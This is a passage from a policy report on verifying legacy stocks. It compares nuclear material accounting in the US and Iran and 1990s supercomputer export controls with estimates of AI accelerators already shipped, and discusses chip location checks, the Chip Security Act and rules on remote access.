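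The department attributed the gap to causes such as poor early measurements, rough estimates of what reactors had made, and plutonium stuck in equipment. The last is plausible, since workers at the Rocky Flats weapons plant in Colorado found about 28 kilograms in the exhaust ducts. There is no sign that anyone stole the missing tonnes, but the accounts alone cannot rule out the theft of a few kilograms. If the United States offered these figures under a treaty covering past stocks, other states would have to accept a gap of that size or decide that no large programme could pass verification.

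### Iran since June 2025

In Iran, inspectors had a good count of the declared stock and then lost track of it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, when Israel began bombing its nuclear sites. This included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade. Inspectors had verified all but 8 of those 440.9 kilograms, which contain up to 265 kilograms of uranium-235, or ten significant quantities.

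The IAEA stopped inspecting when the attacks began, and the United States bombed three sites on 22 June. Iran had told the IAEA that it was taking "special measures" to protect its material but did not specify them. *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* (Rauf, 2025) calculates that the uranium enriched to 60 per cent would fit into 16 or more cylinders, each about a metre long and 12 centimetres wide. A lorry could move them. By February 2026, satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had kept this uranium, but inspectors cannot tell from a picture what a vehicle is carrying.

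Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing prevented it. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), the IAEA said in a confidential report on 13 November 2026 that it still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Inspectors therefore learned from the declaration that the plant existed, but got nothing from it that they could check.

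Iran says it cannot discuss inspections while the American president is threatening further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026, and Iran has also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. Iran reasonably fears that a declared location could become a target, but while it stays silent, no one else can know whether the uranium is under rubble or in a new plant. The IAEA maintains that a state cannot suspend its safeguards agreement, and it has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring inspectors back.

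At the IAEA's board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reported that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks of highly enriched uranium, but by the meeting nobody had checked Iran's for 17 months.

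Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, is fairly hopeful that inspectors could rebuild the account, because they know how many tagged cylinders there were and what was in them. He suggests that IAEA teams help Iranian staff recover the material and sort it by enrichment, which would mean working among unexploded bombs and toxic uranium compounds. But if the teams found only 395 kilograms of the 60 per cent uranium, the missing 46 kilograms could contain more than a significant quantity of uranium-235. Iran might say, perhaps truthfully, that the bombing had scattered it, and inspectors would have trouble proving otherwise.

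Even a perfect recovery would not show that Iran's account was complete. Before the war, inspectors had found traces of undeclared nuclear material at three sites where work had stopped in the early 2000s. They judged Iran's explanations not technically credible and suspected that equipment, and possibly full cylinders of uranium, had been taken to an unknown location.

### Records, access and cooperation

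The methods make different demands on the state and fail in different ways when it refuses.

| Method | Records | Access | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material balance | Amounts of uranium or plutonium in feed, product and waste | Stores, plant and waste containers | Staff who weigh and sample material and explain gaps |
| Estimate of plant capacity | Daily logs, electricity use and shutdowns over the plant's whole life | The plant, even if partly dismantled | Engineers who can explain the process and its losses |
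| Dating of samples | Only the declaration, for comparison | Work surfaces and waste | Permission to take samples out of the country |
| Used-fuel measurements | Operating history and the position of each rod | The fuel, before the state reprocesses or mixes it | Careful unloading under inspection |
| Graphite sampling | Reactor design and, ideally, unused graphite from the same batch | The core, before demolition | A shutdown and permission to drill |
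| Continuous monitoring | An up-to-date list of tagged containers | Frequent visits, seals and cameras | Consent without long interruptions |

Sampling relies least on a state's records, so it could expose North Korea's false declaration within months. Confirming that a declaration is complete depends much more on records, and South Africa could get that confirmation because its government wanted to be believed. Inspectors may find it hard to tell whether a state has lost its records or hidden them.

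Inspectors also have to preserve their own records. Robert Kelley, an American weapons engineer on the 1993 team, was the only member cleared to examine South Africa's bomb designs. In *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*, Kelley (2020) recalls that the IAEA kept the team's detailed notes and photographs locked up and shared them with no member state. By 2004 the agency could find almost none of them. Some turned up in 2008, but a file clerk destroyed them in 2009.

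## Policy studies and audits: computers already installed under earlier export controls

Inspectors cannot tell from a computer's casing what its owner has calculated, although they can use a reactor's graphite to estimate how much plutonium it made. Western governments nevertheless spent decades trying to keep powerful computers from certain buyers. Nobody counted the machines that reached those buyers anyway, so the evidence comes mainly from policy studies and audits.

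### From CoCom to performance thresholds

In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to keep militarily useful goods from the Soviet bloc. According to a CIA file on an early debate, the American delegate wanted CoCom to restrict exports of electronic computers because they had mainly military uses and the Soviet bloc was short of them. By the 1970s European members wanted to sell computers to the East. The Wilson Center's *Computers and the Cold War* describes how the United States kept Britain in the system by letting it export its slower computers.

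CoCom at first rated computers by how much data they could process per second. Lachica (1985), in *Controls on Exports Of Some Computers Are Lifted by U.S*, reported that in January 1985 the United States lifted export controls on small computers with rates below two million bits per second, including the Apple II. Mainframes with rates above 48 million bits per second were in effect banned from the Soviet bloc, according to *Commerce Dept. Will Strengthen Monitoring of Computer Exports*, a press report from the same year.

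*Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, traces the history of the separate rules for the fastest machines. Under a 1984 agreement with Japan, supercomputer buyers in many countries had to accept safeguards such as 24-hour surveillance, limits on who could use the machine, and audits of its activity.

In 1990 CoCom adopted a new measure, composite theoretical performance, expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops). For a single processor, the formula is

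rating = millions of operations per second × (1/3 + word length ÷ 96)

Word length is the number of bits the processor handles at once. A 64-bit processor gets full credit and a 32-bit one gets two-thirds. If several processors share a memory, the formula counts the first at its full rating and each of the others at 75 per cent. Four processors of 300 Mtops each therefore rate 300 + 3 × 225 = 975 Mtops. The rating depends only on hardware, so better software does not change it.

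| Date | Threshold | Applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–91 | 100 million floating-point operations a second (roughly 100 Mtops) | New supercomputers, under the agreement with Japan |
| June 1991 | 195 Mtops | Supercomputers, with safeguards that depended on the country |
| February 1994 | 1,500 Mtops | The same |
| January 1996 | 2,000 Mtops for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian ones | "Tier 3" countries, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel |
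| July 1999 | 6,500 Mtops for military buyers (six months later), 12,300 for civilian ones | Tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 Mtops | Tier 3 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 Mtops | Tier 3 |

Between 1991 and 1999, the highest level of computer performance available to a civilian buyer in China without special permission rose about 63-fold, doubling roughly every 16 months. The comparison is rough because the early thresholds defined a supercomputer, while the later ones set licence requirements.

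The export limits were changing because ordinary computers were getting faster. By 1995 a single-processor workstation could match a single-processor Cray supercomputer from the late 1980s. When President Clinton visited the workstation maker Silicon Graphics in early 1993, an employee asked him to raise the limits because its products now exceeded them.

### Which machines officials could still control

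In 1995, the year after CoCom ended, the US government asked Goodman and colleagues where to set the threshold for computer export controls. They called a computer controllable if officials and manufacturers could track it, monitor it and enforce its proper use at a tolerable cost. They treated controllability as a matter of degree and looked at six features.

| Feature | Easier to control | Harder to control |
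|---|---|---|
| Size | Needs liquid cooling or a special power supply | Runs in an ordinary room |
| Entry price | Over $1 million | Under about $500,000, within the budget of many university departments |
| Number installed | A dozen | Somewhere between 200 and several thousand, depending on which company gave the estimate |
| Age | Just launched | Two or three years old, with an active second-hand market |
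| Upgrades | Need the manufacturer's engineers | The owner can insert more processors |
| Sales | Direct from the manufacturer | Through dealers and other resellers |

From these features they derived a lower bound, below which they thought a threshold would be pointless. The bound was the performance of the most powerful uncontrollable Western machine or the most powerful machine that restricted countries could build themselves, whichever was higher. By 1995 the Western machines were more powerful. Goodman and colleagues put the bound at about 4,200 Mtops that year, 4,800 in 1996 and 7,600 in 1997.

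The Silicon Graphics PowerChallenge illustrates this reasoning. In March 1994 it cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with eighteen, or about $67,000 for each extra processor. If each processor rated 300 Mtops, a figure chosen here for illustration, the two-processor version would rate 525 Mtops, far below the 1994 threshold of 1,500. A buyer could have up to six processors (1,425 Mtops) and stay below the threshold. Adding twelve more later would bring the machine to 4,125 Mtops. On most machines of this type, the owner only had to switch off the power, insert the boards and restart.

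The PowerChallenge belonged to a series with several thousand machines in use, many of them sold through resellers. Goodman and colleagues assumed that such machines become uncontrollable about two years after the first deliveries, once enough are in use and a second-hand market has developed. If deliveries began in 1994, the PowerChallenge would reach that point in 1996, and its full eighteen-processor rating would count towards the bound. The two-year figure was a judgement, and they acknowledged that one year might be more accurate for some models, since companies often made 70 to 90 per cent of a workstation's lifetime sales in its first two years.

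The study by Goodman and colleagues influenced the thresholds of January 1996, but *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, criticised the study's evidence. The study had not measured how many computers leaked to restricted countries or what stopping the leaks would cost. GAO also found that restricted countries could not readily buy machines above 2,000 Mtops from non-American suppliers without controls. The argument that these machines were uncontrollable therefore rested largely on resale and upgrades of American machines, for which there were no figures. Officials could not explain to GAO why they had set the threshold for military buyers at 2,000 Mtops when the study they relied on classed anything below 4,000 as uncontrollable.

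The criticism is fair, though Goodman and colleagues had only about three months and said that better data were needed. Their interviews with manufacturers are good evidence of how a company loses track of its products, but they cannot show how often a lost machine ended up in a weapons laboratory.

### Resale, upgrades and linked machines

One manufacturer told Goodman and colleagues that customers removed half of its high-end machines within four years, or about 16 per cent a year, and nearly all of them within eight to ten. These figures may overstate how quickly the machines went out of use, because customers' old machines may have been installed elsewhere. The manufacturer may no longer know where those machines are.

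To prevent this, American licences forbade the buyer to re-export the machine or pass it on without the Commerce Department's approval. But most exports had no individual licence. Unlicensed exports above 2,000 Mtops made up almost 96 per cent of the total in the two years to 1998. Companies had to report them, and GAO found gaps in the reports. One company named a single reseller as the user although it sold through several, and another gave the purpose of some overseas sales as "resale". A third company's reports were better because its contracts required resellers to identify the final customer.

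Foreign officials told GAO that their governments did not enforce American re-export rules on unlicensed American computers. Between January 1996 and September 1997, 72 percent of the machines went to the least restricted countries, mainly Japan and those in Western Europe. GAO could not determine whether owners there had improperly resold any of them.

Upgrades were harder to track than resales. Silicon Graphics and Cray were confident that they knew where nearly all their machines of this type were, but they could not know how many processors each one now contained. Manufacturers usually relied on their service engineers to notice changes, but owners could install the boards without an engineer. GAO asked government agencies for cases in which restricted countries had illegally upgraded American machines, and the agencies supplied none. This is weak evidence that no such upgrades took place,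 because nobody was checking most machines for them.

The follow-up study *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998) includes a proposal to judge each export by the highest performance it could reach after upgrades. By the figures above, a two-processor PowerChallenge would then have counted as a 4,125-Mtops machine and needed a licence in 1994. Another proposal was for manufacturers to physically alter machines for riskier countries so that owners could not add processors. Both proposals would have worked only for new sales, since machines already abroad had empty slots.

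Owners could also link many workstations, small computers that were sold openly, and use free software to divide the work among them. Goodman and colleagues found that clusters of up to about 16 workstations could rival more tightly integrated machines on many tasks. The clusters did best when each workstation could work alone for long periods, as in image analysis.

Suppose a task takes one workstation 1,600 minutes. A cluster of sixteen could split the work and finish it in 100 minutes, plus the time spent exchanging data. If the exchange takes 5 minutes, the cluster is about 15 times as fast as one machine, but if it takes 300 minutes, the cluster is only four times as fast. Clusters did poorly at weather prediction, which needs a great deal of data exchange. For this reason, Goodman and colleagues did not use clusters to set the lower bound, although they considered most clusters impossible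 to control. The Mtops formula had no approved way to rate a cluster.

Another drawback of strict safeguards was that they gave India a reason to build its own computers. India's weather bureau installed a Cray in 1986 under conditions that kept other Indian scientists from using it. Frustrated by these limits and by the price of foreign machines, Indian engineers built their own from commercially available processors. By the mid-1990s they had installed more than 30 of their Param computers, including some in Russia, Germany and Canada.

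### The 1997 law and what inspectors found

The 1996 rules left exporters to decide whether a buyer in a tier 3 country was civilian. Computer export licences fell from 395 in the 1995 fiscal year to 42 in 1997. Companies then shipped several machines without licences to Russian nuclear weapons laboratories and a Chinese military user. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million.

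Congress responded with a law that took effect on 18 November 1997. It required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling a computer above 2,000 Mtops to a tier 3 country, and gave officials ten days to object. It also required the department to check every such computer after delivery. The law covered only computers exported from that date on, so it did not require checks on the 77 that companies had sent to China without individual licences between January 1996 and September 1997, or on the 19 they had sent to India.

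Some of those earlier sales soon looked unwise. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) reports that, under the new procedure, officials objected to nine proposed exports to buyers who had already received powerful computers without a licence. They approved one and returned the other eight applications, which in effect blocked those sales, but the buyers still had their earlier machines.

The department completed far fewer checks than Congress had ordered. In the first year, companies exported 390 computers that required a check, and the department had completed 104 checks by the time it reported to Congress.

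| Destination | Exported | Checked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 191 | 1 | 0.5% |
| Israel | 82 | 42 | 51% |
| Russia | 33 | 21 | 64% |
| India | 29 | 20 | 69% |
| Others | 55 | 20 | 36% |
| Total | 390 | 104 | 27% |

China had refused all visits until June 1998, which ruled out checks on 105 computers. It then agreed to allow visits, but only for computers with a Chinese end-user certificate. Another 82 had arrived without one because American rules did not yet require it. The department considered it futile to ask to see any of these 187 computers, so they became legacy stock in practice, although the law had made no exception for them.

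At the sites they could visit, officials recorded the computer's serial number, looked for signs of an upgrade, asked who could use it remotely, and considered whether the security seemed too strict for a business. A visit could confirm that the computer was where it should be. But scientists at the US nuclear laboratories told GAO that an owner could easily conceal what the computer was doing, and the visiting officials had no special training in computers. Experts could have learned more by examining data on the computer, but this would have cost more and been more intrusive. By 1998 Commerce officials had stopped reviewing computer logs, and they did no remote monitoring.

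All 104 completed checks were favourable. Another check, still open when GAO reported, found that a distributor had apparently sold two computers to a military user. Two suspected diversions among 106 machines is just under 2 per cent, but officials had not chosen the machines at random and had seen only one in China, so the rate is weak evidence about the other 284. The case does show that visits could detect a machine that had been moved, and the prospect of a visit may have deterred other buyers from reselling.

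The department objected that the law diverted staff from investigations and would become impossible to carry out as cheaper machines passed 2,000 Mtops. GAO replied that the department had offered no analysis of when that would happen. But the number of machines requiring checks was clearly going to grow, because the threshold for checks stayed at 2,000 Mtops even after the government raised the licensing thresholds in 1999.

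Later auditors found similar limits. The full title of GAO's *Export Controls* (2004) describes post-delivery checks as providing "limited assurance" of proper use. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026) found that officers check less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. This figure covers all kinds of goods, not only the chips now under control.

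### Obsolete machines or abandoned controls

On one reading of this history, obsolescence solved the problem. A 1,500-Mtops machine counted as a supercomputer in 1994, but by 2002 a buyer in China could import a computer more than a hundred times as powerful without a licence. Few people would take much trouble to smuggle the older machine. In the 2005 fiscal year, the Commerce Department approved only 13 licences for computers in the main controlled category, worth nearly $4.4 million in total.

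In the second reading, governments stopped controlling machines they could not track. This is closer to the reasoning of 1995, when Goodman and colleagues based their lower bound on what officials could track, regardless of whether the machines below it were harmless. They wrote that it was all but inevitable that an adversary would one day use an American computer to harm Americans. They also found that a large share of the military research tasks they examined needed less than 1,000 Mtops. The government raised the thresholds without first assessing what restricted countries could do with the extra computing power. A companion GAO report, also called *Export Controls* (1998), found that officials had since made this assessment only for nuclear weapons.

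A commercially obsolete computer can still perform an old military task, because the computing power needed for a calculation of a given size does not rise over time. New data can make an old machine more valuable. A US Department of Energy study in June 1998 concluded that India and Pakistan might make better use of computers rated between 1,000 and 4,000 Mtops in their weapons programmes, because their nuclear tests the previous month had given them measurements to work with. Those machines were already below the civilian threshold. The study also concluded that personal computers were adequate for a country designing its first simple bomb.

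Yet a diverted machine gives its owner an advantage only until the owner could lawfully buy an equivalent. If the civilian threshold kept rising as fast as it did in the 1990s, it would overtake a computer rated at ten times its level in about four and a half years. The controls could therefore delay a weapons programme, and the Stanford researchers thought they also forced buyers to pay more and do without the manufacturer's support. By 1998 Goodman, Wolcott and Homer judged the controls "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They had trouble finding tasks that were vital to security, likely to interest a restricted country, and severely hampered without a computer that officials could still control.

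## Estimates for AI chips: what the earlier cases imply for accelerators already shipped

Accelerators become outdated quickly, as 1990s computers did, and officials again have no complete list of where the old ones are. How much exempting them would matter depends first on how many there are.

### How much computing power exists

Analysts measure the stock in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the main chip of the Hopper generation, which launched in late 2022. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the world total at more than 15 million. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, reported Epoch's estimate that in July more than 60 very large sites had the computing power of about 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world total. That implies a total of about 44 million.

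That may be too high, because some of the sites were still under construction. Growth rates provide a check. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The Nvidia sales in Epoch AI's method notes run to October 2025. If the January total describes October, nine months of growth at Li's rate gives about 31 million by July. Both figures come from sales, so they include chips that have since broken or have not yet been installed.

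Blackwell, the generation after Hopper, began selling in volume in 2025. By December 2025, Hopper chips had just over half as much computing power in total as Blackwell chips, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. The older A100 matters much less. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counted 460,904 Hopper chips and 41,208 A100s in the clusters it tracks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Production* treats an A100 as equal to about 0.32 of an H100. At that rate, those A100s had less than 3 per cent of the Hopper chips' computing power.

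Nvidia has only recently started shipping its next generation, Rubin. Google's TPU accelerators are also a growing share of the total. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the second. Juniewicz and You (2026) found in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

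### How long the chips last

Public failure data are scarce. Meta reported that faults in the processors or their memory interrupted Llama 3 training on 16,384 H100s 220 times in 54 days. At that rate, there would be about nine interruptions per 100 chips in a year. Many of those chips probably returned to service after a restart or repair, so the permanent loss should be smaller.

The public dispute over the useful life of AI chips is mostly about accounting. In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry accused large cloud companies of inflating their profits by spreading the cost of chips over too many years. He argued that a chip stays competitive for only two or three. That same year Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half. But a chip can still run after it stops being competitive, so even if Burry is right about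 profits, the chips may last much longer than three years.

Demand may keep chips in use for other work long after laboratories stop training leading models on them. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. An operator short of electricity may still replace old chips with more efficient ones, but this reduces the stock only if the old chips are scrapped rather than resold.

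### Three estimates

Suppose a government requires a governance feature in all new accelerators from the start of 2028. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the stock of 31 to 44 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 would grow to roughly 120 to 175 million by then. The table applies the formula for survival and growth to a starting stock of 150 million, with no retrofitting of old chips.

| | Low | Middle | High |
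|---|---|---|---|
| Old capacity lost each year | 25% | 10% | 3% |
| Yearly growth of the total | 3-fold | 2.5-fold | 1.5-fold |
| Legacy share after 3 years | 1.6% | 4.7% | 27% |
| Legacy share after 5 years | 0.1% | 0.6% | 11% |
| Legacy capacity after 3 years (million H100-equivalents) | 63 | 109 | 137 |
| Legacy capacity after 5 years (million H100-equivalents) | 36 | 89 | 129 |

In the low case, half the old capacity disappears in about two and a half years, close to Burry's view of how long chips stay competitive. The high case assumes that shortages of power or money slow data centre construction and that owners keep nearly all working chips. The exempt chips' share of total computing power varies far more between the cases than their absolute computing power does. Even in the low case, the exempt chips would have more computing power after three years than all the world's AI chips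 had in mid-2026.

According to Epoch AI, training Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a large run achieves 40 per cent of that, 145,000 H100s could train Grok 4 in 100 days. The 36 million left after five years in the low case could do about 250 such runs at once, though in practice many would belong to owners with too few chips, or too slow a network between them, to train a large model.

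The start date matters more than the rate of attrition. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a six-month delay would increase the exempt stock by 58 per cent, from 150 million to about 237 million. At losses of 10 per cent a year, it would take more than four years to fall back to 150 million.

The legacy share also depends on how capacity is measured. Li estimates that capacity for agentic inference (running trained models on long, multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in the same year that raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If that pace continued, the legacy share of agentic inference capacity would fall to 0.7 per cent after three years in the middle case, but Epoch expects the pace to slow.

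### Better algorithms

If the exempt stock loses 10 per cent of its chips a year, the total work it can do still grows as long as software raises the work each chip can do by more than about 11 per cent a year. If it loses 25 per cent a year, the gain per chip has to be more than a third.

Recent progress has probably been much faster than that. Epoch AI found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware explains some of the fall. But even if software only doubled each chip's useful work every year, the exempt chips in the middle case could do nearly six times as much after three years as at the start.

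Better algorithms reduce the number of old chips needed for a given ability every year, which matters if that ability is dangerous in itself, such as finding flaws in widely used software. A rival relying on old chips would still fall behind in building the most advanced model, because everyone else gets the better algorithms too, along with newer hardware. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms and a growing grey market have already undermined the idea of chips as a permanent chokepoint.

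### Which old chips could gain new features

Location checks are the most promising retrofit because many chips can already prove their identity. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less proves that the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is farther away, because a congested network can also cause the delay.

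| Feature | What it needs | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory or inspection | A serial number and access to the building | Any chip |
| Timed location check | A secret key, new software and a network connection | Working prototypes on the H100; Nvidia's own software starts with Blackwell |
| Offline licensing | Firmware that the owner cannot remove or replace | Perhaps some; depends on the existing security functions |
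| Off-switch built into the circuits | A new chip design | None |

Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a successful demonstration of timed checks on H100s. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found that a software-only version looked feasible and fairly cheap. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia as a member, called the proposed requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America, Representative Bill Foster said Nvidia staff had told him privately, though not in writing, that they could do it.

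Trade associations want the checks tested at global scale before any mandate. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, calls this a Catch-22 because the associations oppose the deployment that would provide such a test. That is a fair point about scale, but a prototype on a few H100s does not show whether the checks would withstand an owner trying to defeat them.

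The known weaknesses of location checks are fairly general. If someone extracts a chip's secret key, another device can respond in its place. A chip that does not respond may be broken, in storage or in another country. Officials also cannot tell from a chip's location who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law says mandatory location functions could introduce new security flaws, as any new firmware could.

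*Tracking AI Chips* (2026), a study by Georgetown University's CSET, concluded that timed checks would produce useful leads at a "feasible but non-trivial cost" but had serious shortcomings that other writers had neglected. The researchers compared the checks with physical inspections in more than 10 million simulated scenarios. According to Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any of them. The researchers still recommend inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

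Smugglers have no reason to install the update, but honest owners do if they would lose something without it. Aircraft owners, for instance, lose access to busy airspace if they don't install the required equipment. A chip maker could similarly make repairs and new software depend on the check. Fewer chips would then fail to report, which would leave investigators a shorter list to pursue.

### What current rules do with chips already sold

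The Chip Security Act as introduced in 2025 would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on chips before they are exported or change hands abroad (U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025)). Huizenga's June 2026 text allows more time and alternatives such as inspections, and does not direct the department to require off-switches. The department could order stronger features later, but it would have up to two years to assess them and two more to impose the requirement.

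Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who knows when a "periodic" inspection is coming can move chips beforehand. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the objection is sound, and the department could address it with unannounced inspections.

The Act would reach only a small part of the existing stock. About 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Huizenga's text excludes chips in the United States, and American officials can enforce little inside China. That leaves about 18 per cent, or 6 to 8 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026, and the main duty applies to those chips only when they move.

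A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 regulates the use of chips as well as their sale. The Commerce Department had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, as the law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore lawfully rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy. Exporters and anyone who passes on chips abroad now need a licence if they know a data centre will use the chips to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

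"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, a rating that multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 rates about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Like the Mtops rating of the 1990s, this rating does not account for better software. But linked data centres count as one, which closes the older rules' loophole for clusters.

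According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule can apply when an owner switches an old chip from a permitted use to renting above the limit, even if that owner had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served customers renting above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This penalty relies on operators needing new chips, so the government does not have to seize the old ones. The law firm thinks some of the Commerce Department's claims about whether earlier arrangements were legal are open to challenge.

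The department has treated other operators more leniently. Its May 2026 guidance let "bona fide" data-centre operators continue to use, store, service and dispose of advanced chips until further notice, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The guidance is both a grandfather clause and a servicing exemption, but it did not define "bona fide" or set an end date, so owners cannot know how long it will last.

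The US government has also loosened some limits, as it did with computers in the 1990s. Since January 2026 it has reviewed sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case instead of presuming refusal, though buyers and sellers must meet strict conditions (Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026)). A chip smuggled into China in 2024 may therefore resemble one bought there lawfully in 2026.

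### How well the earlier cases fit

If the average accelerator has the computing power of two H100s, the mid-2026 stock was about 15 to 22 million chips, not far below the 25 million magazines of 1994. But accelerators are much more concentrated than the magazines were. According to Epoch AI, five American companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites that hold an estimated 44 per cent.

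| Earlier case | Where accelerators are similar | Where they differ | Does the lesson transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal boilers | Costly, and need a lot of power | New chips are far better, so owners want them anyway | Slower replacement: mostly fails, unless the new feature is very costly or unpopular |
| Magazines | Portable, with millions of old items abroad | Serial numbers and few large owners | Old stock moves to where demand is highest: transfers |
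| Machine guns | Serial numbers, and high prices that encourage care | Large owners move thousands at a time | A register can limit additions: probably transfers |
| CFCs | Need servicing; smugglers use third countries | Many chips can prove their identity | Passing off new as old: mostly fails. False destinations: transfers |
| Buying ahead | Long warnings and eager buyers | Demand for new chips already exceeds supply | A rush may change who gets chips more than how many exist: untested |
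| Ivory | Owners can store it | Chips lose value with age | Long-term hoarding: mostly fails |
| Gun buybacks | Owners want compensation | A few companies own most of the stock | Lists make collection easier: transfers |
| Nuclear material | A small fraction can be enough to do harm | No proven physical record of past use | Early records matter: transfers. Reconstructing past use: untested |
| Export-controlled computers | Resale, linking and rapid obsolescence | Some chips can answer location checks | Old machines escape attention but still work: transfers |

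Passing off new chips as old ones is harder than it was with earlier goods because the maker knows when it built each chip, and a forger would need a valid secret key as well as a false label. Sellers can more easily lie about the buyer and the destination. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though errors in customs records could explain some of it.

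Tavenner cites one estimate that more than 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in those two years. If each was equivalent to one H100, they made up between 1 and 1.5 per cent of the world's stock in mid-2026, but were enough for three training runs on the scale of Grok 4's. The estimate is uncertain because undetected smuggling has to be inferred from the cases investigators found.

Remote rental has no close parallel among the older goods. A magazine or a tank of CFCs is useful only where it is, but a company can run a model on chips thousands of kilometres away, leaving customs officers nothing to inspect. Inspectors in the 1990s had few ways to check who was using a computer remotely. Officials can learn more today because cloud companies have billing records and can be required to know their customers. Nobody yet knows how well the November rule will work.

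### Waiting out old chips or registering them now

The best evidence for waiting is how fast the total stock of chips is growing. In the middle case, legacy chips fall below 5 per cent of the total within three years, even if their owners do nothing. Old chips also use more electricity for the same work, and leading laboratories stop using them for their largest training runs after about four years. A register costs money and can contain errors, as ATF's does. Owners may also fear that a register will lead to confiscation, or help thieves if it leaks.

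Supporters of registration can point to the absolute amounts, which stay large in all three cases. The best historical evidence comes from New Zealand, where police accounted for nearly all the military-style guns in their records but could only guess at compliance for the rest. South Africa's old operating logs are an example of why it is useful to keep records before anyone needs them. CSET recommends that a single body know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several changes of owner.

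A register of chips and their owners is much easier to make while most of the chips still belong to a few large companies, which strengthens the case for making one soon. In the 1990s, one manufacturer's customers removed half of their high-end computers within four years of buying them. If cloud companies do the same with the Hoppers they bought in 2023 and 2024, many of those chips will reach the second-hand market in 2027 and 2028, and some will go to buyers the chip maker does not know.

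The argument for waiting therefore applies more to expensive measures, such as buying back old chips or forcing owners to replace them, than to keeping a list of them. Large operators presumably already track their chips for accounting and repairs, so the extra cost to them should be modest. The list would still miss chips that smugglers have already moved, and inspectors could not use it to find out what anyone had run on the listed chips.

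Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department keep a record of where each covered chip is and who currently uses it, and let it require sellers and shippers to supply that information. A register that also covered chips in the United States would include most of the world's stock, but it would need a separate law.
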